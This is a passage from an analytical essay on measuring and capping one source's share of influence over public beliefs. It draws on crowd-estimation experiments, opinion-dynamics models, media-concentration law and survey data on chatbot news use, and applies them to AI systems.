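So the group benefited from unequal influence, even though everybody had the same number of contacts. A cap would not necessarily prevent this, because in a population of thousands, a person could have ten times the usual share and still be far below 5%.

The first column of the table is also relevant to how much influence a well-informed source should have. If people's errors were independent and unbiased, the mean of 40 estimates would typically miss the truth by about 0.13 standard deviations. The actual error was 0.69, so most of it must have come from shared mistakes, which a larger crowd would also have made.

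Suppose an AI system had answered the same questions with a typical error of 0.3 standard deviations, unrelated to the crowd's common mistake. By the formula for the best share under a common error, its best share of influence would have been about 84%. That share would have reduced the group's typical error to about 0.28, while a 5% cap would have left it at 0.66.

Becker and colleagues chose the people at the centre of the star networks at random, and accuracy on one question hardly predicted accuracy on another (the average correlations were 0.04 and 0.03 for the two types of question), so the central people were not consistently more accurate than the rest of their groups. The experiment shows that groups follow a central person whether or not that person is right, but it does not show how a group would do with a central source that is right more often than its members.

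### Heavy-tailed estimates

In *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, Centola (2022) called centralization the key network property governing the wisdom of crowds. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) argued in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* that whether central influence helps or harms depends on how people's first estimates are distributed. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012), a simulation study, also concluded that the effect of social influence depends on how diverse and accurate the crowd is at the start.

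Estimates of unfamiliar quantities often have a *heavy tail*, meaning that a few people give answers many times larger than everyone else's. The first estimates of Lorenz and colleagues' students are a good example:

| Question | Truth | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inhabitants of Switzerland per square kilometre | 184 | 2,644 | 130 |
| Length of the border with Italy, in kilometres | 734 | 1,959 | 300 |
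| Murders in 2006 | 198 | 838 | 170 |
| Assaults in 2006 | 9,272 | 135,051 | 4,000 |

On all six questions, the average was too high and the median too low. The average was closer to the truth than an individual's first estimate in only 21% of cases.

Almaatouq and colleagues model central influence by giving one randomly chosen person a fraction ω of all the influence and dividing the rest equally among everyone, including that person. In a hypothetical example, ω is one-third and two crowds of 100 people estimate a number whose true value is 100. In the skewed crowd, 95 people say 90 and five say 1,000. In the symmetric crowd, half say 80 and half say 120.

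| | Skewed crowd | Symmetric crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Group's answer with equal influence | 135.5 | 100 |
| Group's answer with a central person | 120.3 (if they said 90) or 423.7 (if they said 1,000) | 93.3 or 106.7 |
| Chance that the central person brings the group closer to the truth | 95% | 0% |
| Average error with equal influence | 35.5 | 0 |
| Average error with a random central person | 35.5 | 6.7 |
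| Average squared error with equal influence | 1,260 | 0 |
| Average squared error with a random central person | 5,631 | 44 |

In the skewed crowd, five outliers make the average inaccurate. A central person probably belongs to the majority with sensible estimates, so their extra influence dilutes the effect of the outliers. The symmetric crowd has no outliers to dilute, so a central person's extra influence only adds their own error.

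However, the central person improves the skewed crowd's answer in 95% of cases without reducing its average error, because the answer gets much worse in the other 5%. More generally, a randomly chosen centre can never reduce the expected error. If everyone is equally likely to be at the centre, the group's answers, averaged over all possible centres, equal the plain average of the crowd. The error of an average is never larger than the average of the errors, and the same is true of squared errors. Almaatouq and colleagues' theoretical result therefore depends on measuring success by the probability of coming closer to the truth. They acknowledge that the choice of measure matters.

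Almaatouq and colleagues used data from four published experiments, including those of Lorenz and colleagues and of Becker and colleagues, in which 2,885 participants in 99 groups worked on 54 estimation tasks. For each task, they computed a number R between 0 and 1 that measures whether a heavy-tailed distribution (the log-normal) fits the first estimates better than a normal one. Groups were more likely to improve after interacting when R was higher (z = 4.16, p < 0.001). In a second regression, interaction lowered the group's absolute error when R was above 0.5 and raised it when R was below 0.5 (the interaction × R coefficient was −4.89, p < 0.001).

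These regressions show when interaction helps, but not whether one person should have a large share of influence, because they do not compare central with equal networks. Almaatouq and colleagues count every group that interacted as centralised, including Becker and colleagues' equal networks, on the grounds that interaction can only make influence less equal than in a plain average of first estimates. This category contains 582 of their 687 observations. The other 105 come from people who revised alone.

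A randomly placed centre also cannot explain why interaction lowered the absolute error on heavy-tailed tasks. A likelier explanation is that people with extreme estimates move towards the rest of the group. In the skewed crowd, if the five people who said 1,000 switch to 90 after seeing the others' estimates, the group's answer falls from 135.5 to 90 without anyone gaining a large share of influence. This fits Becker and colleagues' finding that people with larger errors revise more.

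Heavy tails are therefore a weak argument against a cap and a better one for combining opinions in a way that ignores outliers. The skewed crowd's median is 90, closer to the truth than any of the table's answers for that crowd. The students' average estimate of Switzerland's population density was too high by a factor of 14, but their median was only 29% too low.

Heavy tails also occur mainly on certain kinds of questions. In *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation* (2013), first estimates were consistent with a log-normal distribution for 84% of 32 questions. But Becker and colleagues found no systematic skew on questions with percentage answers, because nobody can be wrong by a factor of 14 about a number between 0 and 100 unless the true number is small. Many questions of public interest have percentage answers, such as the chance of a recession or the share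 of a budget spent on foreign aid.

### Open discussion

In these experiments, people mostly exchanged numbers. *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát, 2020) extends the idea of central influence to open discussion. Even when everyone can speak to everyone, some people talk more or are more persuasive, so someone can become central without being appointed. Almaatouq and colleagues write that this helps explain why discussion sometimes produces better estimates than exchanging numbers and sometimes worse ones.

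Discussion can improve estimates. In *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014) asked students to estimate 16 quantities, such as the population of London and the height of the tallest building. Some students revised their estimates alone. Others first chatted online for 90 seconds in groups of 8 to 10, where they could see one another's estimates and confidence. Discussion significantly improved individual estimates on 75% of the questions, while students who worked alone did not improve on any. With discussion, the median error for the population of London fell from 4.8 million to about 2.2 million. Discussion significantly improved estimates on the same share of questions whether students were paid for their own accuracy or the group's.

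These gains are not clear evidence for central influence, though, because people in a discussion also exchange reasons. Someone who remembers reading that London has eight million inhabitants can convince the others by saying so, and may deserve a large share of influence on that question.

The Delphi method is designed to let people share information without anyone dominating the group. A moderator collects anonymous estimates and reasons, shares them with everyone and lets people revise their estimates. Gürçay and colleagues cite a review by Rowe and Wright in which Delphi groups did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and tied with them in two. This is modest evidence that people make better use of one another's knowledge when nobody can dominate.

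### Do people average?

The models in the previous sections assume that people move to a weighted average of what they hear, and that the weights stay the same. The first assumption fits the evidence reasonably well. In Becker and colleagues' experiment, 83.5% of first revisions and 80.8% of second revisions fell between the person's previous estimate and their contacts' average. About 9% of revisions moved away from that average, and the rest overshot it. But this test is lenient because it counts any point in between as a success, including no movement.

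The assumption of constant weights holds up less well. Among revisions that fit the model, the average weight people gave their own previous estimate rose from 0.63 in the first revision to 0.74 in the second, and the proportion who didn't change their answer rose from 19% to 35%. *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour* (2016) found something similar in online games with groups of six. When players had to guess a proportion, the median error fell from 11.9 to 10.0 after the first exchange of estimates, but only to 9.8 after the second.

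If people listen less with each round, a source that never changes its position does not end up with all the influence. Between the two revisions, the weight that Becker and colleagues' participants gave to others fell by about 30%. If the direct weight on a fixed source starts at 5% and falls by 30% every round, the source's share of influence levels off at about 16%. Two revisions are too few to tell whether the decline would continue, and people might start listening again when a question returns to the news.

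Friedkin's experiments test the model in which people stay attached to their initial opinions. Members of small groups write down their opinions on an issue before and after discussing it. They then divide a set of chips to show how much each person influenced them, and the model uses these divisions as its weights. The model predicts final opinions fairly well in these groups. However, people may credit the members they ended up agreeing with, which would make the model seem more accurate than it is.

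Whether people recognise repeated information matters more for a dominant source, because naive repetition turns a small direct weight into a large share of influence. In *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks*, Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri (2020) ran experiments with 665 people in Indian villages and 350 students at a university in Mexico City. They assumed that each participant either averages, as in DeGroot's model, or reasons as a Bayesian who allows for repetition, and estimated that 10% of the villagers and 50% of the students were Bayesians. *Econometrica*, which published the study, has since published *A Comment on "Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks"*, so these percentages may not be final.

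The difference between the two samples suggests that no single updating rule describes everyone. A cap that assumes DeGroot averaging could overstate a source's long-run share in a population where half the people discount information they have already heard. But half of the students did not behave like Bayesians, even in a setting much simpler than a national debate.

Dasaratha and He (2019), in *An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning*, tested a predicted effect of naive updating on whole groups. If people who speak in turn overlook repetition, later speakers should be less accurate in denser networks, even though they have more information. This should not happen to people who reason perfectly.

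The experiment had 1,040 online participants and 260 networks of 40 people each. In each network, people guessed in turn whether a hidden state was "left" or "right". Everybody received a private signal that was correct 69% of the time and saw some of the earlier guesses. In half of the networks, each person had a 25% chance of seeing any given predecessor's guess, and in the other half the chance was 75%. Dasaratha and He had announced in advance that they would look at the last eight people in each network:

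| | Sparse networks (25%) | Dense networks (75%) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the private signal alone | 69.2% | 69.2% |
| Gain from seeing others | 8.7 points | 4.1 points |
| Accuracy of the last eight people | 77.9% | 73.3% |

The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.024). In the dense networks, perfectly rational people would have been right at least 96.8% of the time from the 33rd position onwards, and the participants fell far short of that.

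A second version of the experiment suggests that repetition was the cause. The first 32 people saw only their own signals, so their guesses were independent, and the last eight saw some of these guesses. In this version, more information improved accuracy, from 68.2% when people had a 25% chance of seeing each guess to 72.5% when they had a 75% chance.

People failed to notice when others were repeating one another, but they also gave others' guesses too little weight overall. In the sparse case, they saw about eight independent guesses on average. If the first 32 people had all followed their signals, a majority vote of eight guesses would have been right about 86% of the time. Participants were right 68.2% of the time, slightly less often than if they had followed their own signals. In the main experiment, too, the last eight people overrode their own signals in only about 13% of guesses.

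These two mistakes partly offset each other for a source that everyone hears first. People give the source less direct weight because they are reluctant to follow others, but its final share of influence rises because they overlook repetition. Dasaratha and He's main result suggests that the second effect is large enough to matter even in a group of 40.

### From guessing games to public opinion

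Guessing games can establish cause and effect, which data on public opinion rarely can. A commentator may be influential because they are often right, or may simply say what people already believe. Becker and colleagues chose the central person at random, so that person's position must have caused the group to move towards their estimate.

But people care much less about the number of sweets in a jar than about immigration or taxes. On political questions, they may be more attached to their initial opinions, which would reduce any source's share, but they may also feel more pressure to agree with their friends. Lorenz and colleagues excluded leaders, persuasion and group pressure from their experiment, and they expect more herding on questions without a correct answer. Becker describes an older experiment by Deutsch and Gerard in which people conformed more when they could see one another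 than when they were anonymous. We therefore cannot say whether influence shares in public debate would be higher or lower than in these experiments.

People outside the laboratory can also choose their sources. In the star network, 39 people could listen only to the central person, and they received no feedback that might have led them to trust that person less. A source that kept making obvious mistakes in public might lose its audience, but only where people eventually find out the truth.

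The experiments' most serious limitation for a cap is that they are short. After two or three rounds, a non-updating source that will level off below a third can have almost the same share as one that will take over completely. Short tasks can measure direct weight fairly well, but they provide little information about the susceptibility that determines the long-run share.

### Estimating the direct weight of AI advice

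Researchers who study advice usually measure its weight as the distance a person moves towards the advice, divided by the distance between the advice and the person's first estimate. Someone who starts at 60, hears 100 and ends at 70 has given the advice a weight of 25%. The 37% for the first revision in Becker and colleagues' experiment is the same kind of measurement, but the advice came from human contacts rather than an AI system.

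To estimate the direct weight β in the models, such a figure must be multiplied by how often people choose to consult the source, because participants in an experiment receive advice on every question. Suppose people give an AI system's advice a weight of 37% when they see it, but consult the system in only one round out of ten. The average weight per round is then 3.7%. If they also give their starting opinion a weight of 10% in each round, the system's long-run share is 3.7/(10 + 3.7), or 27%. If they consulted it in every round, its share would be 79%.

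Two people can also give advice the same average weight but respond to it very differently. One may move a third of the way towards every piece of advice, while the other copies a third of the answers and ignores the rest. The second person adopts some of the system's errors in full.

When many people receive the same model's advice, the loss of diversity in their estimates is an unreliable sign of the model's influence on the group. In Becker and colleagues' experiments, the standard deviation of estimates fell by 43% in the equal networks and by 42% in the stars, although the central person in a star had about 44% of the influence and each member of an equal network had about 2.5%.

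A calculation makes the point for AI advice. Forty people have independent, unbiased errors with a standard deviation of 10 points, and everyone moves 37% of the way towards a single number:

| What everyone moves towards | Standard deviation of estimates afterwards | Typical error of the group's mean |
|---|---|---|
| The average of the 40 estimates | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| Advice from an AI system with a typical error of 10 | 6.3 | 3.8 |
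| Advice from an AI system with a typical error of 1 | 6.3 | 1.1 |

Diversity falls by the same amount in all three cases, but the group's accuracy stays the same, gets much worse or improves. An experiment on AI advice therefore has to measure the group's error as well as its diversity. To find the system's share of influence, the experiment should also vary the advice at random. If some groups get advice that is ten points higher than others get, and their final averages are four points higher, the system's share is 40%.

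### Groups of language models

Language models increasingly discuss questions with one another, and these discussions are easier to measure than human ones because researchers can record every agent's opinion in every round. In *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts*, Bause, Niederle and colleagues (2026) fitted the Friedkin–Johnsen model to groups of five agents that discussed multiple-choice questions for five rounds. Each group ran on one of three language models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini. An agent's opinion was the set of probabilities it gave to the possible answers. The researchers made the agents differ by telling them to play roles, such as a doctor, a mathematician or a careless student, or to write in different styles.

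The model fitted closely, with an average squared error of 0.002 in the probabilities. With five agents, however, it has 25 free parameters, which give it a lot of freedom to fit the data. Bause and colleagues found that the best parameters varied widely from one question to the next.

The agents usually reached a consensus, and one or a few of them had most of the influence. Stubborn agents became the most influential, as the Friedkin–Johnsen model predicts for people. Confident agents tended to be more stubborn, and an agent's confidence relative to the others predicted its influence better than its absolute confidence did. From these and other features, a statistical model predicted with 90% accuracy whether a given agent would become the most influential in its group, but answering "no" for every agent would already be right 80% of the time.

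Concentrated influence was not necessarily bad for these groups. More competent agents tended to have more influence, and some groups did better than a plain average of their members' initial opinions. Bause and colleagues explain when this happens with a weighted version of the equation that relates diversity to error:

squared error of the group = weighted average of the members' squared errors − weighted variance of their opinions.

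Moving influence to the most accurate agent reduces the average individual error, weighted by influence, but it also reduces the diversity of estimates, because a group that follows one agent no longer benefits from errors that cancel out. Concentrating influence makes the group more accurate only if average error falls by more than diversity does. This is often the case when confidence is a good guide to accuracy, but if agents are confidently wrong, the group would do better with equal influence.

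Because influence shifts with the question, a share averaged over many questions can be misleading. If each of five agents completely dominates the discussion on a different fifth of the questions, every agent has an average share of 20%, as in a group of equals, but the effective crowd size on each question is 1 instead of 5. Similarly, an AI system that people consult mainly about medicine or law could have a share of influence over all questions well below a cap while determining people's answers to nearly every question in that field.

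## Measurements of one source's share outside the laboratory

Media regulators were trying to measure and limit a single source's influence on the public long before chatbots existed. A source's share of influence depends on how many people use it (its reach), how much it shifts their views (its direct weight) and how far its influence then spreads from person to person. Most measures in use cover only one of these.

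### Attention shares in the news media

The standard measure of concentration, the Herfindahl index, is the sum of companies' squared market shares, so its inverse has the same form as the effective crowd size. On a scale that goes up to 10,000, Prat (2015 working paper *Media Power*; revised version in the *Journal of Political Economy*, 2018) cites values of 545 for American radio, 253 for television stations and 191 for daily newspapers. These correspond to about 18, 40 and 52 companies of equal size. The US Department of Justice regarded markets below 1,500 as unconcentrated.

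A market can look competitive on this measure even when many people get all their news from one company. Prat imagines a country of 20 million people in *Measuring and Protecting Media Plurality in the Digital Age* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2020). Ten million get all their news from one television channel, TV1. Five million split their time equally between a second channel, TV2, and a newspaper. The last five million split their time equally among TV2 and three other sources. Both channels have ten million viewers, but TV1 is far more dangerous because its viewers have no other source of news.

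Prat therefore starts from individuals. A source's *attention share* is the fraction of a person's news consumption that goes to the source, averaged over the population. It is 50% for TV1 and 18.75% for TV2. In the DeGroot model, this would be the source's average direct weight if people weighted each source by the time they spent on it and gave no weight to themselves or to one another.

### From attention to power

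Prat defines the power of a media owner by how much worse than the opponent a candidate can be and still win with the owner's help. Candidate B has quality σ, between 0 and 1, and candidate A has quality 1 − σ. In honest outlets, a fraction σ of news items favours B. One owner, whose outlets have a combined attention share of a, wants A to win and publishes only items that favour A.

Suppose each voter remembers a single news item and votes accordingly. With probability a, the item comes from the biased owner. Otherwise it favours A with probability 1 − σ. Candidate A's share of the vote is then

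a + (1 − a)(1 − σ) = 1 − (1 − a)σ.

This is at least one half as long as σ is no greater than 1/(2(1 − a)). Since B is better than A by 2σ − 1, the largest difference in quality that the owner can overcome is

a / (1 − a),

up to a maximum of 1. An owner with a 15% attention share has an index of 0.176, and one with 50% can decide any election. If voters remember one item each, the index is also the largest lead in votes that the owner could overturn.

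The owner can have even more power if some voters remember more. People who remember many items rarely vote for the wrong candidate by chance, but if most of what they read favours A, they all make the same mistake. Prat's worst-case index assumes whichever mix of memory capacities among voters helps the owner most.

In one of Prat's examples, half of the population never visits a certain website, 30% use it as one of three news sources and 20% use it as one of four, so its attention share is 15%. Suppose B's quality is just below 0.75, so that slightly more than a quarter of honest items favour A. People with three sources get a third of their items from the website, all favouring A, and about a quarter of the rest also favour A. Just over half of their items therefore favour A, and if they remember all of them, they all vote for A. If everyone else remembers one item, A also gets a quarter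 of the votes of people who never visit the website and about 44% of the votes of people with four sources. A then wins with 30 + 12.5 + 8.75 = 51.25% of the vote. The worst-case index is therefore 2 × 0.75 − 1 = 0.5, nearly three times the simple index.

Prat applied both indices to a 2012 survey by the Pew Research Center, which asked about 3,000 Americans which news sources they followed. For sources that people used every day or almost every day, the results were as follows (the attention shares are worked back from the simple index):

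| Owner | Reach | Attention share | Simple index | Worst-case index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp (Fox News, *Wall Street Journal*) | 31% | 18% | 0.221 | 0.419 |
| Comcast (NBC, MSNBC) | 27% | 13% | 0.153 | 0.333 |
| Time Warner (CNN, plus Comedy Central, which Prat includes although Viacom owned it) | 25% | 11% | 0.120 | 0.286 |
| Yahoo | 13% | 5% | 0.057 | 0.162 |
| *New York Times* | 8% | 3% | 0.031 | 0.101 |

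On the simple index, News Corp could have overturned a lead of 22 percentage points, enough to change the result of almost every US presidential election. But both indices are upper bounds, because they assume that voters suspect nothing and never abandon a source that has become biased.

Prat used a study by DellaVigna and Kaplan to get closer to actual influence. It covered 1996 to 2000, when Fox News became available in areas with about 35% of the US population. The Republican vote share rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in those areas than elsewhere. The upper figure changes the gap between the parties by 1.4 points. Given Fox News's attention share, a change of that size would result if only 8.5% of voters were open to manipulation. With that percentage, News Corp's index falls from 0.221 to 0.016, which still gives it about a 10% chance of being able to swing a presidential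 election.

Using Martin and Yurukoglu's estimate of Fox News's effect instead would raise the channel's own index from 0.014 to as much as 0.087. Estimates of how strongly people respond thus differ by a factor of six, even for one of the most closely studied news sources in the world.

The study of Fox News comes closer to measuring an influence share than any attention share does, because it compares whole areas and so includes people who never watched the channel but heard its views from neighbours who did. It leaves out influence on people in other areas, and it measures votes rather than beliefs. It also cannot give a share directly, because that would require varying what Fox News broadcast.

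Kennedy and Prat (2019) extended the calculation of attention shares to 36 countries, using an online survey of more than 72,000 people. They had to assume that people spend equal time on each source they use. According to Columbia Business School, at least one media organisation in every country had an attention share of 8% or more, and so would have exceeded a 5% cap. A source's influence share can be much smaller than its attention share if people are sceptical, or much larger if they pass on what they hear.

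### Legal limits on a media owner's share

Germany explicitly caps a company's share of television viewing time. Under the Interstate Media Treaty, an agreement among the country's 16 states, a company whose channels account for 30% of viewing over a year is presumed to dominate public opinion. The presumption can apply from 25% if the company is also strong in related media markets. Such a company cannot get licences for more channels or buy stakes in them. It must also reduce its influence, for instance by selling holdings or giving airtime to independent producers. Because the limit applies to total share, it covers growth through popularity as well as through takeovers.

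No private broadcaster is close to the limit. In 2024 the two largest groups, RTL and ProSiebenSat.1, had 21.5% and 14.2% of viewing. KEK, Germany's commission on media concentration, concluded in its latest report that a law aimed at television falls short when people are moving to large platforms that use algorithms and AI to deliver content. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's summary of the report, KEK has been warning of this shift since 2018.

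The states now want to change the law. Their joint broadcasting commission, the Rundfunkkommission (2025), called for a full reform that would cover companies with a major influence on which content people can reach and find. taz's *Staatsvertrag zu KI-Plattformen* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the plans for a new treaty included rules for providers of AI-based information systems. The draft would also allow the businesses of companies such as Google, Meta and TikTok to be split up, according to *Marktmacht von Big Tech begrenzen* (2026), an article in Menschen Machen Medien, a trade union's media magazine. These companies would then have to open their advertising sales or content distribution to other companies.

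A later article in the same magazine, *Medienaufsicht regelt* (2026), describes a plan to turn KEK into an advisory body and let the heads of the state media authorities decide. The treaty was still a proposal in late November 2026. Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry association, said an update of the law was overdue.

Extending a limit on viewing time to AI would require deciding what to count, because time spent with a source may not reflect its influence. A person may watch the news for half an hour without changing their mind about anything, then act on an answer they got from a chatbot in ten seconds. The legal classification of AI services is also unsettled. *KI im Mediensektor* (2026) mentions a legal opinion that the media authorities commissioned on how to classify services such as ChatGPT and Perplexity, which people can use like search engines.

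The American cap, set by a 2004 law, limits one owner's television stations to a combined potential reach of 39% of the country's households with a television. A household counts if the owner has a station in its local market, whether or not anyone there watches it, but UHF stations count for only half the households in their market. An owner at the limit cannot expand into new markets but may attract any number of viewers in its existing ones. In 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which administers the cap, reopened the question of whether to keep it.

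This cap applies only to broadcast stations, so an AI service has no share to count under it. Prat's essay points out that the FCC's ownership rules would not have prevented Facebook, the second most important US news source in 2017, from buying Fox News, the most important.

The FCC tried to measure media diversity across several kinds of media. Its 2003 Diversity Index gave television a weight of 33.8%, newspapers 28.8%, radio 24.9% and the internet 12.5%, and divided each weight equally among the outlets in a local market. In a city with five radio stations, each had a weight of about 5%. But this method gave the *New York Times* the same weight as the *Staten Island Advance*. A federal appeals court did not object to the general goal but struck the index down for its "irrational assumptions and inconsistencies". A cap on an AI system's share of influence would need better-justified weights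 to survive a similar challenge.

Britain assesses media mergers case by case, without a fixed threshold. In 2017 the government asked the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) whether 21st Century Fox, which Rupert Murdoch controlled, should be allowed to take over the broadcaster Sky. The European Commission had no objection on competition grounds, but the CMA examined how much of the country's news the Murdoch family would control, because the family also controlled News Corp, the owner of *The Times* and *The Sun*.

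When Fox bid for Sky, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) calculated attention shares from a survey in which 2,894 people named the news sources they used. Sky had about 6% and News Corp about 3%. Their combined share would have been about 10% (the figures are rounded), behind only the BBC and ITN. The CMA recommended allowing the takeover only if Fox sold Sky News. Fox lost Sky to a higher bid from Comcast.

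The CMA was thus prepared to intervene at a share of about 10%, although the BBC and ITN had larger shares. It also considered who controls a source and under what rules, including the BBC's duty to be impartial and the separate editorial control of the three channels ITN supplies. But this kind of review starts with a merger, so an AI company that grew by attracting users would not trigger a review, however large it became.

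### Do such limits improve public knowledge?

The main argument for limits on media ownership is that they make it harder to suppress bad news. In the simple model in Prat's essay, a politician who wants to keep a scandal out of the news has to compensate every outlet that could report it for the readers and prestige lost by not doing so. The total cost rises with the number of independent outlets, until the politician can no longer afford it.

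There is good evidence that news coverage itself makes politicians more accountable. Prat cites Snyder and Strömberg, who found that US representatives with more press coverage in their districts are less ideologically extreme and vote against their party leaders more often. Besley and Burgess found that Indian governments provided more food aid and disaster relief in areas with higher newspaper readership. Ferraz and Finan found that Brazilian voters were less likely to re-elect corrupt mayors where more people could hear local radio.

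The evidence on concentration is weaker. In countries where the five largest newspapers have less than 75% of the audience, the most senior elected politician stays in office for about five years on average, compared with over ten years where they have more. This is only a correlation, and long-serving leaders may also help friendly owners buy up the press.

None of these studies compares what people know before and after a country introduces a cap. They also concern deliberate manipulation, whereas the theorem on influence shares concerns a source's honest mistakes. A company that never suppressed anything could still make a large public's beliefs less accurate by having too much influence on them. The record of media law shows that governments can define and enforce limits on a source's audience, but it doesn't show that a cap on influence would make people better informed.

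### How many people get news from AI

The best recent figures come from the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of its annual international survey of news consumption. In the survey, 10% of respondents used a chatbot for news at least weekly, up from 7% a year earlier, but only 1% called AI their main source of news. Weekly use was 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. It was also above average at the political extremes, at 16% on the far left and 15% on the far right.

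These are measures of reach. An AI system's attention share must be considerably lower, because people who use chatbots for news tend to follow the news closely. Among the heaviest news consumers, 18% use chatbots for news, compared with 7% of people who check the news once a day. If the average user has four other sources and spends equal time on all five, chatbots have about a 2% attention share, far below News Corp's in 2012.

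AI can also shape opinion on subjects other than news. Someone who asks about a medicine or a historical event may not think of the question as news. Many people read AI-generated answers in search engines without deciding to use a chatbot. By March 2026, Google had introduced its AI summaries in every surveyed country except France, although it restricts them for breaking news.

Generative AI use is concentrated in one provider. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025*, which covers six countries, 34% of people had used a generative AI tool in the past week and 22% had used ChatGPT. So about two-thirds of weekly users used ChatGPT, though some of them also used other systems. These figures cover all uses, not just news, and they measure how many people use each system, not how many questions it answers.

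The Reuters survey also contains some indirect evidence about direct weight. It found that 20% of people trust news from AI chatbots, with 44% of chatbot users and 17% of everyone else doing so. In the 27 countries where it asked, 9% of people used chatbots for news and 4% said they always or often clicked through to the original sources, so roughly half of the users usually rely on the chatbot's version. These figures don't show how far an answer moves anyone's opinion, which researchers have measured mainly in experiments on advice.

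A third of the people who use chatbots for news ask them how reliable a news source is. This gives chatbots a form of influence that the models in the earlier sections leave out, because those models treat the trust matrix as given. If a chatbot persuades a million people to stop believing a newspaper, the newspaper loses influence and its rivals gain some, but the chatbot's own share may not change.

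Changes in language are another sign of what people take from models, though people can adopt a model's vocabulary without adopting its opinions. After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, words that language models favour, such as "delve", became much more common in scientific abstracts, and some also became more common in recorded talks and podcasts. In written text, the increase is mainly a measure of reach, because it shows how many authors let a model draft or edit their work. In unscripted speech, people have to pick up the words themselves, from a model or from someone else, so the increase can reflect both direct weight and spread.

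### How varied are the answers?

If millions of people get their information from the same few systems, the range of what those systems tell them also matters. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) measured that range for 27 systems and 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop. They gave every system the same 200 kinds of request on each topic, such as asking for an essay. They used a language model to split the answers into about 70 million claims and grouped the claims that meant the same thing.

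Their measure of variety, Hill–Shannon diversity, comes from ecology, where it describes the number of species in a habitat. If pᵢ is the fraction of all claims that belong to group i, the diversity is

D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

D is the number of equally common claims that would give the same diversity. If one claim makes up half of what a system produces and two others make up a quarter each, D is 2.83. The formula for effective crowd size gives 2.67 for the same fractions because it gives more weight to the most common claim.

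A sample from a more varied source tends to miss more of its rare claims, so samples of equal size would understate the differences between sources. Wright and colleagues therefore reduced their samples until each covered about the same fraction of what its source would produce. For comparison, they took up to 40 of the top Google results for each topic. The averages over all topics were:

| Source | Diversity of claims |
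|---|---|
| Typical model, answering from memory | 940 |
| Typical model, given relevant web pages | 1,596 |
| GPT-5, the most diverse system | 2,621 |
| Top Google results | at least 3,110 |

The search results were at least 18.7% more diverse than GPT-5's answers. The University of Copenhagen's announcement of the study, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), describes GPT-5 as at least 18.7% *less* varied than Google, but the correct figure for that comparison is 15.7%.

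Wright and colleagues also found that diversity has increased over the past three years in every family of models except Alibaba's Qwen. The largest gains from one generation to the next came with GPT-5 and Google's Gemma 3. This is evidence against the view that language models are steadily narrowing the range of available knowledge, though it does not cover models released since 2025. However, larger models gave less varied answers than smaller ones. On topics specific to one country, the models' claims also matched the English Wikipedia more closely than the local-language one for five of the eight countries tested.

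The comparison with Google is about what a population could see in total, since hardly anyone sends a chatbot 200 requests or reads 40 web pages on the same topic. It also doesn't measure accuracy, so a system that made up a different falsehood for every user would score very well on diversity.

Hill–Shannon diversity measures how varied a source's output is. It doesn't measure the three parts of an influence share, which are how many people use the source, how far they believe it and what they pass on. A more varied system could have the same share as a uniform one, because differences between its answers average out in a large population. Variety can still protect people from all making the same mistake, but only if the errors in different answers are in different directions.

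### An AI system's full share

Nobody appears to have estimated an AI system's full influence share in a real population. The closest attempt, a simulation by Tsirtsis and colleagues, combined measured shifts in AI-edited posts with assumed susceptibilities.

Existing data on use are compatible with almost any answer. Suppose, as in the Reuters survey, that 10% of people consult chatbots every week, and that they all use the same one. In each weekly round, users give it a third of their attention on some question, slightly less than the weight that people gave to their contacts' average in the first revision of Becker and colleagues' experiment. Everyone divides the rest of their attention evenly among the whole population. The chatbot's average direct weight is then 3.3%. If it never changes its position, the Friedkin–Johnsen model gives these long-run results:

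| Susceptibility λ | Weight in a user's final opinion | Weight in a non-user's final opinion | Chatbot's influence share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18% | 1.6% | 3.2% |
| 0.9 | 44% | 21% | 23% |
| 0.99 | 84% | 76% | 77% |

The same reach and direct weight could therefore satisfy a 5% cap or exceed it fifteenfold, depending on susceptibility, which neither the surveys of AI use nor the measures of media concentration record. In the second row, non-users make up 90% of the population, and a fifth of what they end up believing comes from a system they have never opened.

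## Writing and checking a cap on an AI system's share

A regulator could write the cap like this: for every question in class Q, an AI system's influence share in population P over period T is at most c. The share can have a definition that needs no model of how people update. Suppose the system's answer had been one point higher throughout the period. The share is the number of points by which the population's average opinion would have ended higher:

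(1/n) Σᵢ ∂yᵢ(T)/∂a ≤ c,

where a is the system's answer, yᵢ(T) is person i's opinion at the end of the period and n is the number of people. In the DeGroot and Friedkin–Johnsen models, this is the influence share after T rounds. It counts only what the system originates, because a pure conduit has no answer of its own to vary.

The average can hide influence that runs in opposite directions. If half the population moves towards the system's answer and the other half moves equally far away from it, the share is zero, although the system has split the population. *Absolute centrality in a signed Friedkin-Johnsen based model* (Shrinate and Tripathy, 2024) extends the model to networks with such antagonism. A cap could account for it by averaging the absolute size of each person's response.

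### Who fixes the terms

The regulator would have to name the population in which the share is measured, because a system with a 2% share among all adults could have a 60% share among junior doctors on questions about drug doses. The regulator would also have to define the class of questions. It should contain only questions with true answers, and the cap should apply to each one separately, since an average over many questions can hide complete dominance on a few.

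The period determines how often influence can circulate, so the regulator has to state it in rounds of discussion as well as in months. The period also has to begin before people first consult the system, because otherwise the system's first answers count as people's own starting opinions.

The number c expresses how much error a society is willing to accept from one source, which is a decision for a legislature. It could follow from a simple calculation. If the system's typical error is σ_A (the root mean square, which includes any bias), then with a share of c it typically moves the public's estimate by cσ_A. A legislature that tolerates a shift of E should therefore set

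c = E/σ_A.

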